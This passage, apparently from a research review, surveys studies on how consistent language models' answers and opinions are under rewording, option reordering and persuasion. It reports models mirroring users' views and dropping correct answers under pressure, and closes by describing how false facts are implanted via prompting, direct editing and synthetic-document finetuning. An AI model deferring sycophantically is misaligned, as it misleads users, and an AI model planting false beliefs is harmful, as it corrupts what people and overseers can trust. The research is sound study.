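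Suppose a model says "Yes" 92% of the time, whatever the question. Two of its answers would match by chance in about 85% of cases (0.92² + 0.08²), so an observed agreement of 90% would give a kappa of only 0.32. A similar tendency may explain the low figures for GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, which also agreed with each other on 92.9% of the prompts. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026), which tested models' stances on politicians' social media posts, reports a more extreme case. DictaLM never expressed opposition to any political group, which is consistent but hardly evidence of a political attitude.

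Some changes of answer may also have been reasonable. Alhetelah and Ahmad, for example, asked whether higher education should cost students nothing and, in a paraphrase, whether it would be fair to make it accessible "without financial burden". Someone who favors grants for poorer students over free tuition could say no to the first question and yes to the second.

Models can also change their answers when factual questions are reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on four sets of factual and mathematical questions, using two automatic checks to discard paraphrases that changed the meaning. Average accuracy usually changed by no more than five percentage points, yet for some models up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases contained conflicting answers. In the multiple-choice tests of *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based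 Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), models gave more than one answer to 15–30% of questions.

These figures use a stricter measure than 90% agreement, which makes them seem much worse. If each of six wordings has an independent 10% chance of producing an unusual answer, 47% of questions will get at least one unusual answer. So it isn't clear that models' opinions are less stable than their factual answers.

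The reasons for the instability may still differ. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) points out that a changed answer to a factual question usually signals an error or sensitivity to the prompt. When asked an opinion question, a model may treat the wording as evidence about how to respond.

### Option order, labels and scales

A model can have the right information and still give an answer that depends on the format of the question. In a multiple-choice example from *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026), the small model Phi-3-mini had to say which type of energy a radiator gives off. With the options in the order heat, light, solar and electrical, it correctly chose A. When the researchers moved "heat" to B, C and D in turn, the model still chose A every time, even though A was now wrong.

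In those three versions, "heat" still received 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and the option in position A received all the rest. The model therefore favored the correct answer and the first position rather than guessing among four options, and it favored the first position more strongly.

Survey questions about opinions have a similar problem. *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?* (Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models on 1,235 questions, each with five reworded answer scales and six orders of the options. It covered both the base models, which are trained only to predict text, and versions further trained to follow instructions (instruction tuning). The base models often favored early options and sometimes switched sides of the scale on the same question. Instruction tuning cut the variance of the responses by about half.

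This large improvement has two possible explanations. Instruction tuning may weaken the effect of wording on a model, or it may make the model put more probability on one answer, so that the same wording effect changes fewer answers. The effect of instruction tuning may also vary. In *Causal Understanding by LLMs* (2025), paraphrasing questions about cause and effect changed the answer probabilities of the instruction-tuned Dolly models more than those of models that had only been pretrained.

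The order of information in a prompt sometimes affects a model's answers more than the wording does. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) reports tests of two models on 24 scenarios. Paraphrasing a scenario kept the probability estimates within a small margin in 93.8% of cases for one model and 100% for the other. Moving the evidence to the beginning kept them within that margin in only 70.8% and 81.3% of cases, respectively.

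Small changes in a model's answers can also add up across a questionnaire. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) used the Political Compass, a 62-item questionnaire that places people on an economic and a social scale. Models' answers to the original and paraphrased English items correlated at 0.92, but paraphrasing still moved the economic scores of four models by 0.9 to 2.5 points. A shift in the same direction on many items hardly affects the correlation, but it does change the total score.

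### What moves a yes-or-no answer

Someone with a settled view who says yes to "Do you approve?" should say no to "Do you oppose?" But language models often say yes to both or no to both. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) investigated why, using 1.35 million trials across 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families.

Let *p*₊ be the probability that a model endorses an action when "yes" is the endorsing answer, and *p*₋ the probability when "no" is. Huang separates the model's stance *z* from its bias *b*:

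*z* = *p*₊ + *p*₋ − 1

*b* = *p*₊ − *p*₋

If a model endorses an action with probability 0.9 under one form of the question and 0.5 under the other, its stance is 0.4 in favor and its bias toward "yes" is also 0.4. Both quantities range from −1 to 1.

The bias can have several sources. Huang also varied the order of the options and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a total bias of −0.91, made up of −0.70 for the word "no" and −0.21 for whichever option came last. GPT-5.6-Luna appeared nearly unbiased at −0.08, but it showed a bias of 0.42 toward affirming whatever the question proposed when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order. Luna would have ranked among the most coherent models on a test that only reversed the question.

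Despite these biases, the models had fairly stable moral views. Huang also had them rate each course of action on numerical scales, using 24 combinations of scale, wording and direction. Estimates of a model's stance typically varied by about 0.14 on a scale from −1 to 1. The ratings also closely matched the decisions models stated in their own words, with a median correlation of 0.87. Much of the instability in the yes-or-no answers therefore came from the answer format. However, the dilemmas were familiar and their text was fixed, so a model might be less consistent about an unfamiliar case.

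### Moral advice in conversation

Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026), in *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, tested models in a more natural setting, where a simulated user asks for advice. They ran 48,000 conversations with Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro about 200 dilemmas on which reasonable people could disagree. Each user raised one consideration for an action and one against it. Another model rated the advice from −1 ("definitely do not do it") to 1 ("definitely do it"), and its ratings exactly matched those of human raters 86% of the time.

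The researchers checked whether the models' advice changed when, and only when, it should. Talk about the weather made no difference to any model. New, relevant facts moved the average judgment by up to 0.66 on everyday dilemmas. Claude was less responsive, and on dilemmas an AI agent might face, new reasons in favor of acting moved its judgment by only 0.15.

No model passed every test. Swapping the order of the two considerations reversed the advice in 13% to 22% of cases, and splitting them into separate messages reversed it in 10% to 24%. The models tended to favor whichever consideration came last. Three of the four also moved slightly toward a view the user had stated, though this is an effect of social pressure rather than rewording.

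The order of the considerations significantly affected average judgments only when they came in separate messages. There the model replied to one consideration before it had seen the other, and it might have treated the later one as an objection to its advice. That is a bigger change than swapping two clauses in a question. The researchers also chose evenly balanced dilemmas, which would have made reversals more common. Because of cost, they ran the conversations with only one random seed per model. Some reversals could therefore be random, since models don't always give the same output even at temperature zero.

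### Stance, indifference and inconsistency

Political tests often place a model between left and right. Nikolaev (2026), in *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, instead asked models about issues that divide people in the same political camp, such as nuclear power and the legal status of sex work. Models rated their support for one of two opposing positions on a five-point scale, with indifference in the middle. The two positions have no natural order, so a model that favors whichever comes first contradicts itself.

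Nikolaev found that large and small models rarely professed indifference and were often incoherent. When they took stances, they agreed with one another to a remarkable degree. Stances, indifference and incoherence partly resemble attitudes, neutrality and nonattitudes, respectively.

A coherent stance most resembles an attitude. Models answering at random would not agree with each other, so their shared stances must have some cause other than chance, perhaps similar training texts. But an attitude is strong only if it also resists challenges and guides behavior, and a questionnaire doesn't test either of these.

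A neutral answer is harder to interpret. A person who picks the middle of a scale may be neutral, have mixed feelings, or have no opinion. A model may also have learned in training to avoid taking sides. If its advice to a voter or a town planner consistently leaned one way, that would suggest it had only learned to say it was neutral.

Incoherent answers are weak evidence of a nonattitude. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), which is about the people whose ratings developers use to train models, lists three signs of nonattitudes from earlier survey research: the answers do not predict behavior, are unrelated to the person's other attitudes, and are inconsistent over time. Contradictions within a questionnaire resemble only the third sign. Converse's respondents without opinions answered as if at random, whereas a model that always picks the first option is completely predictable.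 Claude Sonnet 4.5 contradicted itself badly on Huang's yes-or-no questions but rated the same dilemmas coherently. To show that a model has no attitude, researchers would need to find no consistent leaning across several answer formats.

### Whether reasoning steadies opinions

Many models can write out intermediate steps before answering, which helps greatly in mathematics. In *Think Again!*, Kour, Nakash and colleagues (2025) tested whether writing out steps also makes models' opinions more stable. They asked ten models 12 to 38 questions on each of 20 topics and repeated every question five times. The models answered directly, after reasoning, or after reasoning and then reconsidering their answer.

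Kour and colleagues' reliability score is 1 when a model always gives the same answer to a question, and it falls as the answers differ more. Averaged over the ten models, it was 0.92 for direct answers, 0.90 with reasoning and 0.88 with reconsideration. Reasoning lowered the score in nine of the ten models. Since the prompt stayed the same and the models ran at their normal temperature, these scores measure random variation, not sensitivity to rewording. Kour and colleagues suggest that different chains of reasoning may lead to different conclusions.

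A separate score measured whether answers to different questions on a topic expressed a consistent view. The average rose slightly, from 0.52 for direct answers to 0.56 with reconsideration. Part of this gain may come from more moderate answers, because a model that is neutral about everything gets a perfect score. Llama 3.3 70B repeated its direct answers almost perfectly (0.99) but had the least consistent views within topics (0.36).

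Huang's results for newer models are more favorable to reasoning, at least for biases that come from the answer format. Reasoning brought the total yes-no bias closer to zero by 0.70 in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 0.28 in Claude Opus 5. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it nearly eliminated the pull toward the last option but not the pull toward a particular word. In GPT-5.6-Luna, the pull toward affirming the question fell from 0.42 to 0.22, although the total bias hardly changed. When asked for reasoning at the low setting, Sonnet 4.6 wrote none in 96.5% of its answers.

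The two studies are compatible. Reasoning can make a model less dependent on superficial features of the question while adding random variation. It does not remove order effects, which Tennant and colleagues found in models that were also using their default reasoning.

Newer models do not always answer more consistently when the wording changes. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compares models' answers to a political survey before and after its instructions were reworded. Agreement with the original answers averaged a kappa of 0.96 for GPT-4o, but 0.80 for the later GPT-5.4 and 0.76 for Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

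### Scoring one claim under ten wordings

A researcher can score how stable an answer is under rewording by combining the agreement rate with the spread in log-odds. The agreement rate is the share of paraphrases that get the most common answer, which *Hallucinations Live in Variance* (2026) calls paraphrase consistency. The spread is the standard deviation of the claim's log-odds across the paraphrases. Log-odds are useful here because percentage points understate the variation when probabilities are close to 0 or 1.

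The table compares two imaginary models on the claim that goldfish can remember things for months. It gives the probability each model assigns to the answer that affirms the claim, with the log-odds in parentheses.

| Question | Affirming answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can goldfish remember things for months? | Yes | 0.97 (3.48) | 0.55 (0.20) |
| Can a goldfish's memory last for months? | Yes | 0.95 (2.94) | 0.58 (0.32) |
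| Is it true that goldfish can remember things for months? | Yes | 0.98 (3.89) | 0.52 (0.08) |
| Do goldfish have memories that can last for months? | Yes | 0.96 (3.18) | 0.60 (0.41) |
| Are goldfish able to remember things for months? | Yes | 0.94 (2.75) | 0.57 (0.28) |
| Is it false that goldfish can remember things for months? | No | 0.92 (2.44) | 0.54 (0.16) |
| Are goldfish incapable of remembering things for months? | No | 0.88 (1.99) | 0.62 (0.49) |
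| Is it wrong to say that goldfish can remember things for months? | No | 0.90 (2.20) | 0.56 (0.24) |
| Is it a mistake to think goldfish can remember things for months? | No | 0.60 (0.41) | 0.53 (0.12) |
| Is it untrue that a goldfish's memory can last for months? | No | 0.35 (−0.62) | 0.48 (−0.08) |

Both models favor the affirming answer under nine of the ten wordings, an agreement rate of 90%. But Model A's log-odds have a mean of 2.27 and a standard deviation of 1.40, while Model B's have a mean of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.17. Model A's log-odds vary about eight times as much with wording, but on average they are also much further from zero, the point at which a model favors neither answer. Model B is close to undecided under all ten wordings.

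Wording can affect a model's log-odds even when its agreement rate is 100%. If Model A's log-odds were 3 higher in every row, it would affirm the claim all ten times, with a lowest probability of 0.92, but the spread of its log-odds would still be 1.40.

Model A's log-odds average 3.25 when the affirming answer is "Yes" and 1.28 when it is "No". The model may be biased toward the word "Yes", or it may have trouble with negative questions. A researcher who used only the first five wordings would have found perfect agreement and missed this difference.

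Ten paraphrases give only a rough estimate, since nine matches out of ten are compatible with a true rate from about 60% to 98%. When a developer doesn't reveal a model's probabilities, researchers can estimate them by asking each paraphrase many times. They should also check that the model's first word matches the answer it then writes. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) cites evidence that when the two disagree, the written answer changes less when the options are reordered.

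The spread across paraphrases also helps in judging other effects. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026), a study of how models give in to pressure, found that, in log-odds, differences between kinds of pressure were 2.1 times as large as differences between paraphrases. If the two had been equal, an apparent effect of pressure might have come only from wording.

### Predicting which answers survive

Testing many paraphrases takes time, so it would help if a model's answer probability or stated confidence predicted the result, and probability does to some extent. *Bits or permutations?* describes an earlier conjecture that the order of the options matters most when a model is unsure between its top two or three choices. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* supports this with tests of 41 models and model versions on 12 sets of questions, where answers changed more often when the models' probabilities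 were more spread out.

*Consider, Then Choose* (2026) gives a more direct test. Models sorted texts into one of 20 categories, once with the categories in their original order and once shuffled. The researchers grouped the questions by the probability of the top answer, calculated in a way that did not depend on the order:

| Probability of the top answer | Answers that changed after shuffling |
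|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | More than a third |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.9 to 0.999 | About 17% |
| 0.999 and above | 7% |

An answer with a probability of 0.999 or more still changed about one time in fourteen. The probability a model assigned to its top answer after reading the whole list was also much less informative. It rose only from 93% to 99.5% across these groups, while the rate of changed answers fell to about a fifth of its initial level. So probability under a single prompt can be a poor guide to robustness, even when a more careful estimate is a fairly good one.

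For moral judgments, the closest evidence comes from Huang's numerical ratings. When a model's ratings clearly favored one course of action, its yes-or-no answers usually agreed across question forms. When its ratings were nearly balanced, the answers often split. Huang describes this with the formula

*p*± = σ((θ ± *m*)/*s*)

where θ is the stance from the ratings, *m* is the push from the question's form, *s* is how gradually the model moves from one answer to the other, and σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability. A large θ hides the push without removing it. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was nearly undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas in the main analysis and still showed almost no push, so it was robust to these changes. Gemini 3 Flash also looked unbiased on average, but it was nearly undecided on only three dilemmas, and the formula revealed two large pushes in opposite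 directions.

Stated confidence has much less support. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), models asked to think again were more likely to keep answers that had a high probability, but their stated confidence was only weakly related to that probability. Asking a model to think again also mildly challenges its answer, so the study did not test rewording alone. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that models sometimes express high confidence even when their probabilities are spread over many answers.

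A model's stated confidence also changes with the wording of the request for it. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that switching between equivalent prompts moved 4.0% to 9.1% of answers across a confidence threshold of 0.8. It also describes confident-looking errors that rewording might not expose. The researchers checked nine mistakes by a DeepSeek model, and four reappeared in all three further attempts at the question.

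No one seems to have published a test of whether a model's stated confidence predicts which of its opinions stay the same when the question is reworded, or whether it predicts this better than answer probability does. Researchers could test this fairly simply by recording both measures under one wording of each question and seeing which better predicts the answers under nine other wordings.

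## Language models argued out of their answers

A paraphrase gives a model no reason to change its answer, but an argument might. Suppose a model says that goldfish remember things for months, a user replies by describing an experiment in which trained goldfish forgot everything within a day, and the model withdraws its claim. The model may have responded to the evidence, as a believer should. It may instead have deferred to the user and would have backed down even without hearing of an experiment, which researchers call sycophancy. Or it may have had no settled answer, in which case almost any addition to the prompt could have changed what it said.

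A language model may change its answer in response to a good argument, out of deference, or because it had no settled answer. The first is compatible with having a belief, while the other two count against it. A test that only counts reversals cannot distinguish these reasons.

### Four rounds of persuasion

In *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) asked six models 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a message was hate speech. To exclude ambiguous cases, the researchers kept only questions that another model, GPT-4o, answered with a probability of at least 95%.

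GPT-4o also wrote the persuasive messages, all of which argued for the wrong answer and could include invented facts. One question was whether identical twins can have different genders. A logical appeal described a rare mutation, an appeal to credibility cited a genetics institute, and an emotional appeal asked the model to imagine holding a newborn boy and girl. In a fourth approach, the researchers just repeated the claim.

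Each conversation used one of these approaches for up to four rounds. After every round, the researchers asked the original question again and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They left this check out of the conversation so that it could not affect the next round. The robustness score is 100 minus the percentage of questions on which the model had gone from the right answer to the wrong one by the fourth round:

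| Model | General knowledge | Medicine | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 84.0 | 42.9 | 88.2 | 71.7 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 57.9 | 28.8 | 61.1 | 49.3 |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 60.7 | 17.2 | 19.6 | 32.5 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 45.3 | 12.7 | 7.2 | 21.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9 | 4.7 | 45.5 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 4.3 | 1.5 | 4.7 | 3.5 |

Llama 3.2-3B gave up almost every correct answer, and 82.5% of its changes came after a single message. The Qwen model with 7 billion parameters was more robust on average than the version with 72 billion. In five of the six models, medical answers were the easiest to overturn.

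The researchers also tried six variations, such as a polite tone, added statistics or a claim of authority, and the effects depended on the model. A claim of authority raised Mistral 7B's robustness score on hate speech from 45.5 to 75.4. A low self-esteem instruction lowered GPT-4o-mini's score by an average of 19 points.

A high score can reflect stubbornness, because every message argued for a falsehood and a model that ignored all arguments would score 100. In a follow-up test, an instruction to keep correct answers in the face of persuasive arguments raised GPT-4o-mini's average score from 60.1 to 95.0, although it gave the model no information about twins or medicine. Low scores are also ambiguous, because GPT-4o's confidence on a question doesn't show that a much smaller model had a settled answer to it.

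### Asking for confidence

People who express an attitude repeatedly can become harder to persuade. Petrocelli, Tormala and Rucker found that this is partly because repetition makes them clearer about what their attitude is. To test whether models benefit in a similar way, Huang and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 5 with every answer, but average robustness fell in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and question set.

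Qwen 2.5-7B had one of the largest drops, from 61.1 to 4.9 on hate speech under ordinary persuasion. GPT-4o-mini lost an average of 18.7 points across all conditions, but its general-knowledge and medical scores changed by about a point or less under ordinary persuasion, so most of its losses in those two areas came when the researchers added one of their variations.

Robustness rose in the other six combinations: Llama 3.2-3B on all three question sets, Mistral 7B on general knowledge and medicine, and Llama 3.3-70B on medicine. Their scores are six of the seven lowest in the table, so they had little room to fall.

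The scoring may also explain part of the rise. If a model gets a question wrong at the start, it cannot go from right to wrong, so the question counts as robust. Asking for confidence could therefore raise the score by making a model's first answers worse. This may have happened with Mistral 7B. After the researchers trained it to resist persuasion, 91.9% of its first answers were correct, but this fell to 79.1% when they asked for its confidence.

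Huang and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the overall decline. Putting confidence into words may bring out uncertainty that a plain answer would hide. Producing a rating may interfere with whatever keeps the answer stable. Or the rating may have little connection to anything stable inside the model. This last possibility would better explain why asking for a rating didn't help than why it did harm.

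The comparison with people is also loose, because someone who states an opinion three times can remember doing so, whereas these models never saw their earlier answers or ratings. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found that models become more confident in an answer they have already chosen and more resistant to changing it, but also give too much weight to advice that contradicts them. A closer test of the human finding would keep a model's earlier statements in the conversation.

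The ratings gave some indication of which answers would change. When a model reversed its answer, its confidence started at an average of 4.2 out of 5 and fell in each round before the reversal. Confidence stayed high for answers that never changed. Initial ratings of 1 to 3 often dropped close to zero by the second round, while ratings of 4 or 5 declined gradually. But only the initial rating is a prediction, because the model gave the later ones after reading the messages that went on to change its answer.

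### Which positions hold

Many political and moral questions have no agreed answer, so researchers test whether a model keeps the same position. Kabir, Esterling and Dong (2025), in *PReSS*, gave 12 models 19 statements about economic policy. Each model responded to each statement alone, to the statement with a supporting argument, and to the opposite statement with an argument supporting it. Models that leaned left overall kept the same position in 48% of cases, and models that leaned right did so in 58%.

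Stability varied greatly by topic. The small model Qwen2.5-3B almost always kept a left-wing position on whether freer markets make people freer, but on many other topics it switched sides more than half the time. Models with the same overall leaning could also differ on a single topic. On the socialist principle "from each according to his ability", an OLMo model held a left-wing position and a Gemma model a right-wing one, while a Mistral model moved to whichever side it was given an argument for.

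But the third version of each statement both reversed the statement and added an argument, so a model that tends to agree with whatever it reads would look unstable even if the argument had no effect.

*MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025) avoided this problem by keeping the question neutral and changing only the accompanying documents. It took 107 disputed issues from Encyclopedia Britannica's ProCon website, along with about a thousand arguments written by people. Models answered with no documents, documents for one side, a three-to-one mixture, or equal numbers for each side. The researchers tested five models on every issue and four more on the ten issues that divided those five most.

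Claude 3.5 Haiku did not lean either way on removing historic statues. It supported removal every time after reading only arguments in favor, and opposed it 97.2% of the time after reading only arguments against. Llama 3.1 405B always gave a negative verdict on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law, when every document criticized it, but did so only 6.7% of the time when one of the documents defended it.

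Each of the five models also had issues on which even one-sided documents made no difference, and sometimes the documents shifted a model's position in the opposite direction. For example, arguments against banning TikTok made Llama 3.1 8B 12.2 percentage points more likely to favor a ban.

Documents can also change how a model treats the question. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of trials without documents, but it never refused when it had arguments to read, even evenly balanced ones. Balanced arguments don't obviously favor either side, so the model may have taken its task to be judging the documents rather than giving its own opinion.

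*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of conversation on 38 topics in Brazilian Portuguese. In the direct version, a simulated user asked for the model's opinion and pressed for an answer over five turns. In the indirect version, the user argued about the topic without asking for an opinion. The user favored the claim in one conversation, opposed it in another and was undecided in a third. A separate model judged which side the final reply took.

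A model mirrored the user on a topic if it agreed with the claim when the user favored it and disagreed when the user opposed it. The median rate of mirroring across 13 models was 50% with direct questions and 79% with argument, but individual models differed widely:

| Model | Mirrored the user when asked directly | Mirrored the user under argument |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3% | 7.9% |
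| Kimi K2 | 31.6% | 23.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.1% | 86.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 34.2% | 94.7% |

When asked directly, nearly all of the nine larger models stood by the scientific consensus on the shape of the Earth, evolution, climate change and homeopathy. Seven of the nine also supported same-sex marriage whichever side the user took. The models mostly mirrored the user's views on euthanasia, online betting and veganism. When the user argued with them, most models also mirrored the user's views on abortion, gun access, the death penalty and economic policy, and some did so even on vaccines, climate change and evolution.

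Part of this increase may come from the scoring. In the indirect conversations, the judge counted conceding the user's points as a sign of agreement, but a model can concede that an argument is strong without accepting its conclusion.

A model that rarely mirrors users may still have no positions of its own. Under argument, Claude Haiku 4.5 either stayed neutral with every user or took the side opposite the user's on 21% of topics. A model that always contradicts the user depends on the user's view as much as one that always agrees. Kimi K2 is a clearer case of stability because it took the same side with different users on 60.5% of topics under argument, slightly more than when asked directly.

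### Telling the reasons apart

The simulated users who took a side in Nogueira and colleagues' conversations both stated a view and argued for it, so the results do not separate deference from persuasion. One finding suggests that settled and unsettled positions respond differently. A user's skill at arguing seemed to matter when the model already had an opinion, but less capable users appeared to do just as well when it started out neutral.

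In *Challenging the Evaluator*, Kim and Khashabi (2025) held the argument constant and varied how they presented it. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions and paired each model's answer with a conflicting answer and its reasoning from another model. The model either read the opposing reasoning as a user's reply or saw it side by side with its own and was asked to judge which answer was more accurate.

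On average, models accepted the opposing answer 56.1% of the time when it came from a user and 43.6% of the time when they acted as judges. The 12.5-point gap is a rough measure of deference. It was much larger for some models, such as Llama 3.3-70B, which accepted the opposing answer 86.0% of the time from a user and 56.5% as a judge. GPT-4o-mini was the only model that accepted it less often from a user (37.6%) than as a judge (46.1%).

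When users bluntly stated what the answer should be, without giving reasons, models changed their answers in 84.5% of cases. The rate was only 24.1% when the challenge, also without reasons, was formally worded and asked the model to weigh the proposed answer against its earlier analysis.

Comparing how often models give up wrong answers and right ones can help show whether good arguments work better than bad ones. When a user gave full reasoning, models abandoned 66.4% of their wrong answers and 45.2% of their right ones, a gap of about 21 percentage points. But the formal challenge without reasoning still produced a gap of 15 points. The wrong answers may have been less settled to begin with, or the models may have recognized the right option once the user named it. Argument quality therefore probably accounts for only part of the larger gap.

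*A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) comes closer to isolating deference. The study tested eight models with challenges that contained no argument, such as expressions of doubt or disappointment, using five wordings of each type. But one type claimed that an expert disagreed, which is some evidence if the model has reason to trust the claim.

An unsettled answer should vary even when nobody challenges it. Kabir and colleagues tested this by measuring how much the meaning varied across 20 responses to each statement, collected without any argument. In a randomly chosen pair of one stable and one unstable position, the unstable one had the more variable responses 78% of the time for the best-predicted model but only 54% for the worst, where chance would be 50%.

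Variation across repeated answers can therefore reveal some unsettled answers, but a lack of variation doesn't show that an answer is secure. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Illusions of Confidence?*, selected 995 questions that a Qwen3 model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. When they added misleading context, such as other AI agents agreeing on a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 33.8%. These answers had looked stable until something contradicted them, like the belief in brushing one's teeth that McGuire studied.

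Xu and colleagues propose checking whether a model also knows related facts. Their score multiplies how often the model answers the main question correctly, *p*, by the geometric mean of how often it answers *m* related questions correctly:

score = *p* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₘ)^(1/*m*)

If a model always answers the main question correctly but gets two related questions right 90% and 40% of the time, it scores √0.36, or 0.6. In a milder test of the same Qwen3 model, misleading messages from other agents lowered accuracy by 17.6% for the answers with the highest scores and 28.8% for those with the lowest. Related knowledge seems to offer some protection, but it wasn't randomly assigned, so facts with many familiar connections may be more secure for other reasons.

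These designs separate the reasons for a change only when researchers compare conditions:

| Reason for the change | Comparison that would reveal it | Closest existing design |
|---|---|---|
| Deference to the user | The same argument with and without a user behind it | Kim and Khashabi |
| A good argument | Sound and unsound arguments with the same source, tone and length | Kim and Khashabi, in part |
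| No settled answer | Repeated neutral questions before any challenge | Kabir and colleagues |

Triedman and Shmatikov's neutral questions also remove deference to the user, but a model might still defer to a document because it looks authoritative. None of these studies makes all three comparisons on the same questions.

### Robustness to argument and to rewording

A model can be robust to rewording and still give way to argument. Qwen3.5-397B gave the same moral verdict on both versions of all ten paraphrased scenarios in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), but it mirrored the user on 92.1% of topics in Nogueira and colleagues' indirect conversations. The two studies used different questions, and ten pairs are too few to establish near-perfect consistency, but such different results are hard to explain by a single underlying robustness. Krosnick and Schuman's surveys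 suggest a similar split in people.

Kabir and colleagues, however, found that stable positions tended to survive other disturbances too, including instructions to answer as a left-wing or right-wing person. Training models toward right-wing views turned about 58% of unstable left-wing positions into stable right-wing ones, but converted stable left-wing positions much less often. These results suggest that some kinds of robustness are correlated, although none of the tests used simple paraphrases.

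The wording of a challenge can also determine whether it succeeds. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026) tested four models with three phrasings of the same challenge and found, for every model, only moderate agreement between phrasings on whether the model held its answer. *Talked Out of the Truth* found that the kind of pressure mattered more than its wording. The two results are compatible, because a kind of pressure can have a steady average effect over many questions even if the result on any one question depends on the phrasing.

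To test directly whether the answers that vary least with neutral rewording also change least under argument, researchers would need to try both on the same questions and the same model. Triedman and Shmatikov already have suitable data, since they asked about every issue in six neutral wordings, with and without documents. A fair test would compare answers that start at the same probability. A simple correlation would be misleading, because an answer with a probability near 50% is easy to change by either method.

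## Facts implanted by training: tests of belief depth

When a model changes its answer in response to an argument, it is often unclear whether it had a settled answer beforehand, because nobody knows exactly which training text the answer came from. Researchers can avoid this problem by implanting a false fact, because they then know what they put into the model and how, and can compare its answers with those of the original model. They can also implant the same fact by several methods and test which version best withstands argument.

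Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did this with 24 false facts. They measured what they call belief depth, which is how far an implanted fact generalizes to related contexts, survives scrutiny and challenge, and resembles genuine knowledge inside the model. The facts came in four grades of plausibility:

| Grade | Number of facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law |
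| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in August 2022 |
| After the cutoff | 5 | The US government abandoned its April 2025 tariff plan within days |

Facts dated after a model's cutoff, when its original training text ends, are the easiest to implant because the model has learned nothing that contradicts them. Even before implanting, the model's answers often fitted the false version of these events, since the real events were surprising and the false version was often that they had not happened. High scores on these facts are therefore weaker evidence that the implanting worked.

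### Three ways to implant a fact

For each fact, the researchers wrote several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true. In one of these worlds, professionals bake cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, use frozen butter and add a quarter cup of vanilla extract. For most tests, they implanted one fact at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose parameters are public.

The simplest method was prompting, which leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Claude wrote 20 sets of instructions designed to convince the model of the fact, and the researchers used whichever set worked best.

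Direct editing changes a small part of the model. The editing program, AlphaEdit, looks for the layer of the network that seems to store an association, such as the one between baking cakes and 350°F. It treats the layer's parameters as a matrix *W* that turns a representation of the subject, *k*, into a representation of what the model associates with it. It then looks for a change Δ such that

(*W* + Δ)*k* = *v* and Δ*k*₀ = 0

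Here *v* represents the new association, 450°F, and *k*₀ stands for representations from 20,000 samples of Wikipedia text, which the edit should not change.

The third method, synthetic document finetuning, trains the model on invented documents. A language model wrote about 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents that presented the false fact as true. The researchers then trained Llama on these and 40,000 real web documents, as if the invented ones were ordinary text. The invented documents came to about 20 million tokens (words or word fragments) per fact and cost about $80 to generate.

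The methods did very differently on the three kinds of test:

| Test | Prompting | Direct editing | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the fact in tasks and reasoning | Mostly succeeded | Mostly failed | Mostly succeeded |
| Keeping it under scrutiny and debate | Often failed | Failed | Succeeded, except on some egregious facts |
| Ordinary probe | Read most facts as true | Mostly failed | Read most facts as true |
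| Adversarial probe | Detected most facts as false | Detected most facts as false | Missed all after-cutoff facts and three of five before-cutoff facts |

### Using the fact elsewhere

A model that believes cakes bake at 450°F should use that number in other tasks as well as repeat it. Slocum and colleagues gave a model trained on this false fact practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. They also asked about consequences of the fact without mentioning it, for example which safety rules a commercial bakery needs. Other questions asked for rough estimates of quantities that depend on the fact indirectly, such as a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long its ovens last and therefore on how hot they run. Another model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one, and the researchers left out ambiguous answers.

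Prompted models and models trained on synthetic documents both used most of the facts in this way, although they did less well with egregious facts in the practical tasks. The inverse-cube law affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Direct editing often implanted one detail or consequence of a fact without the rest.

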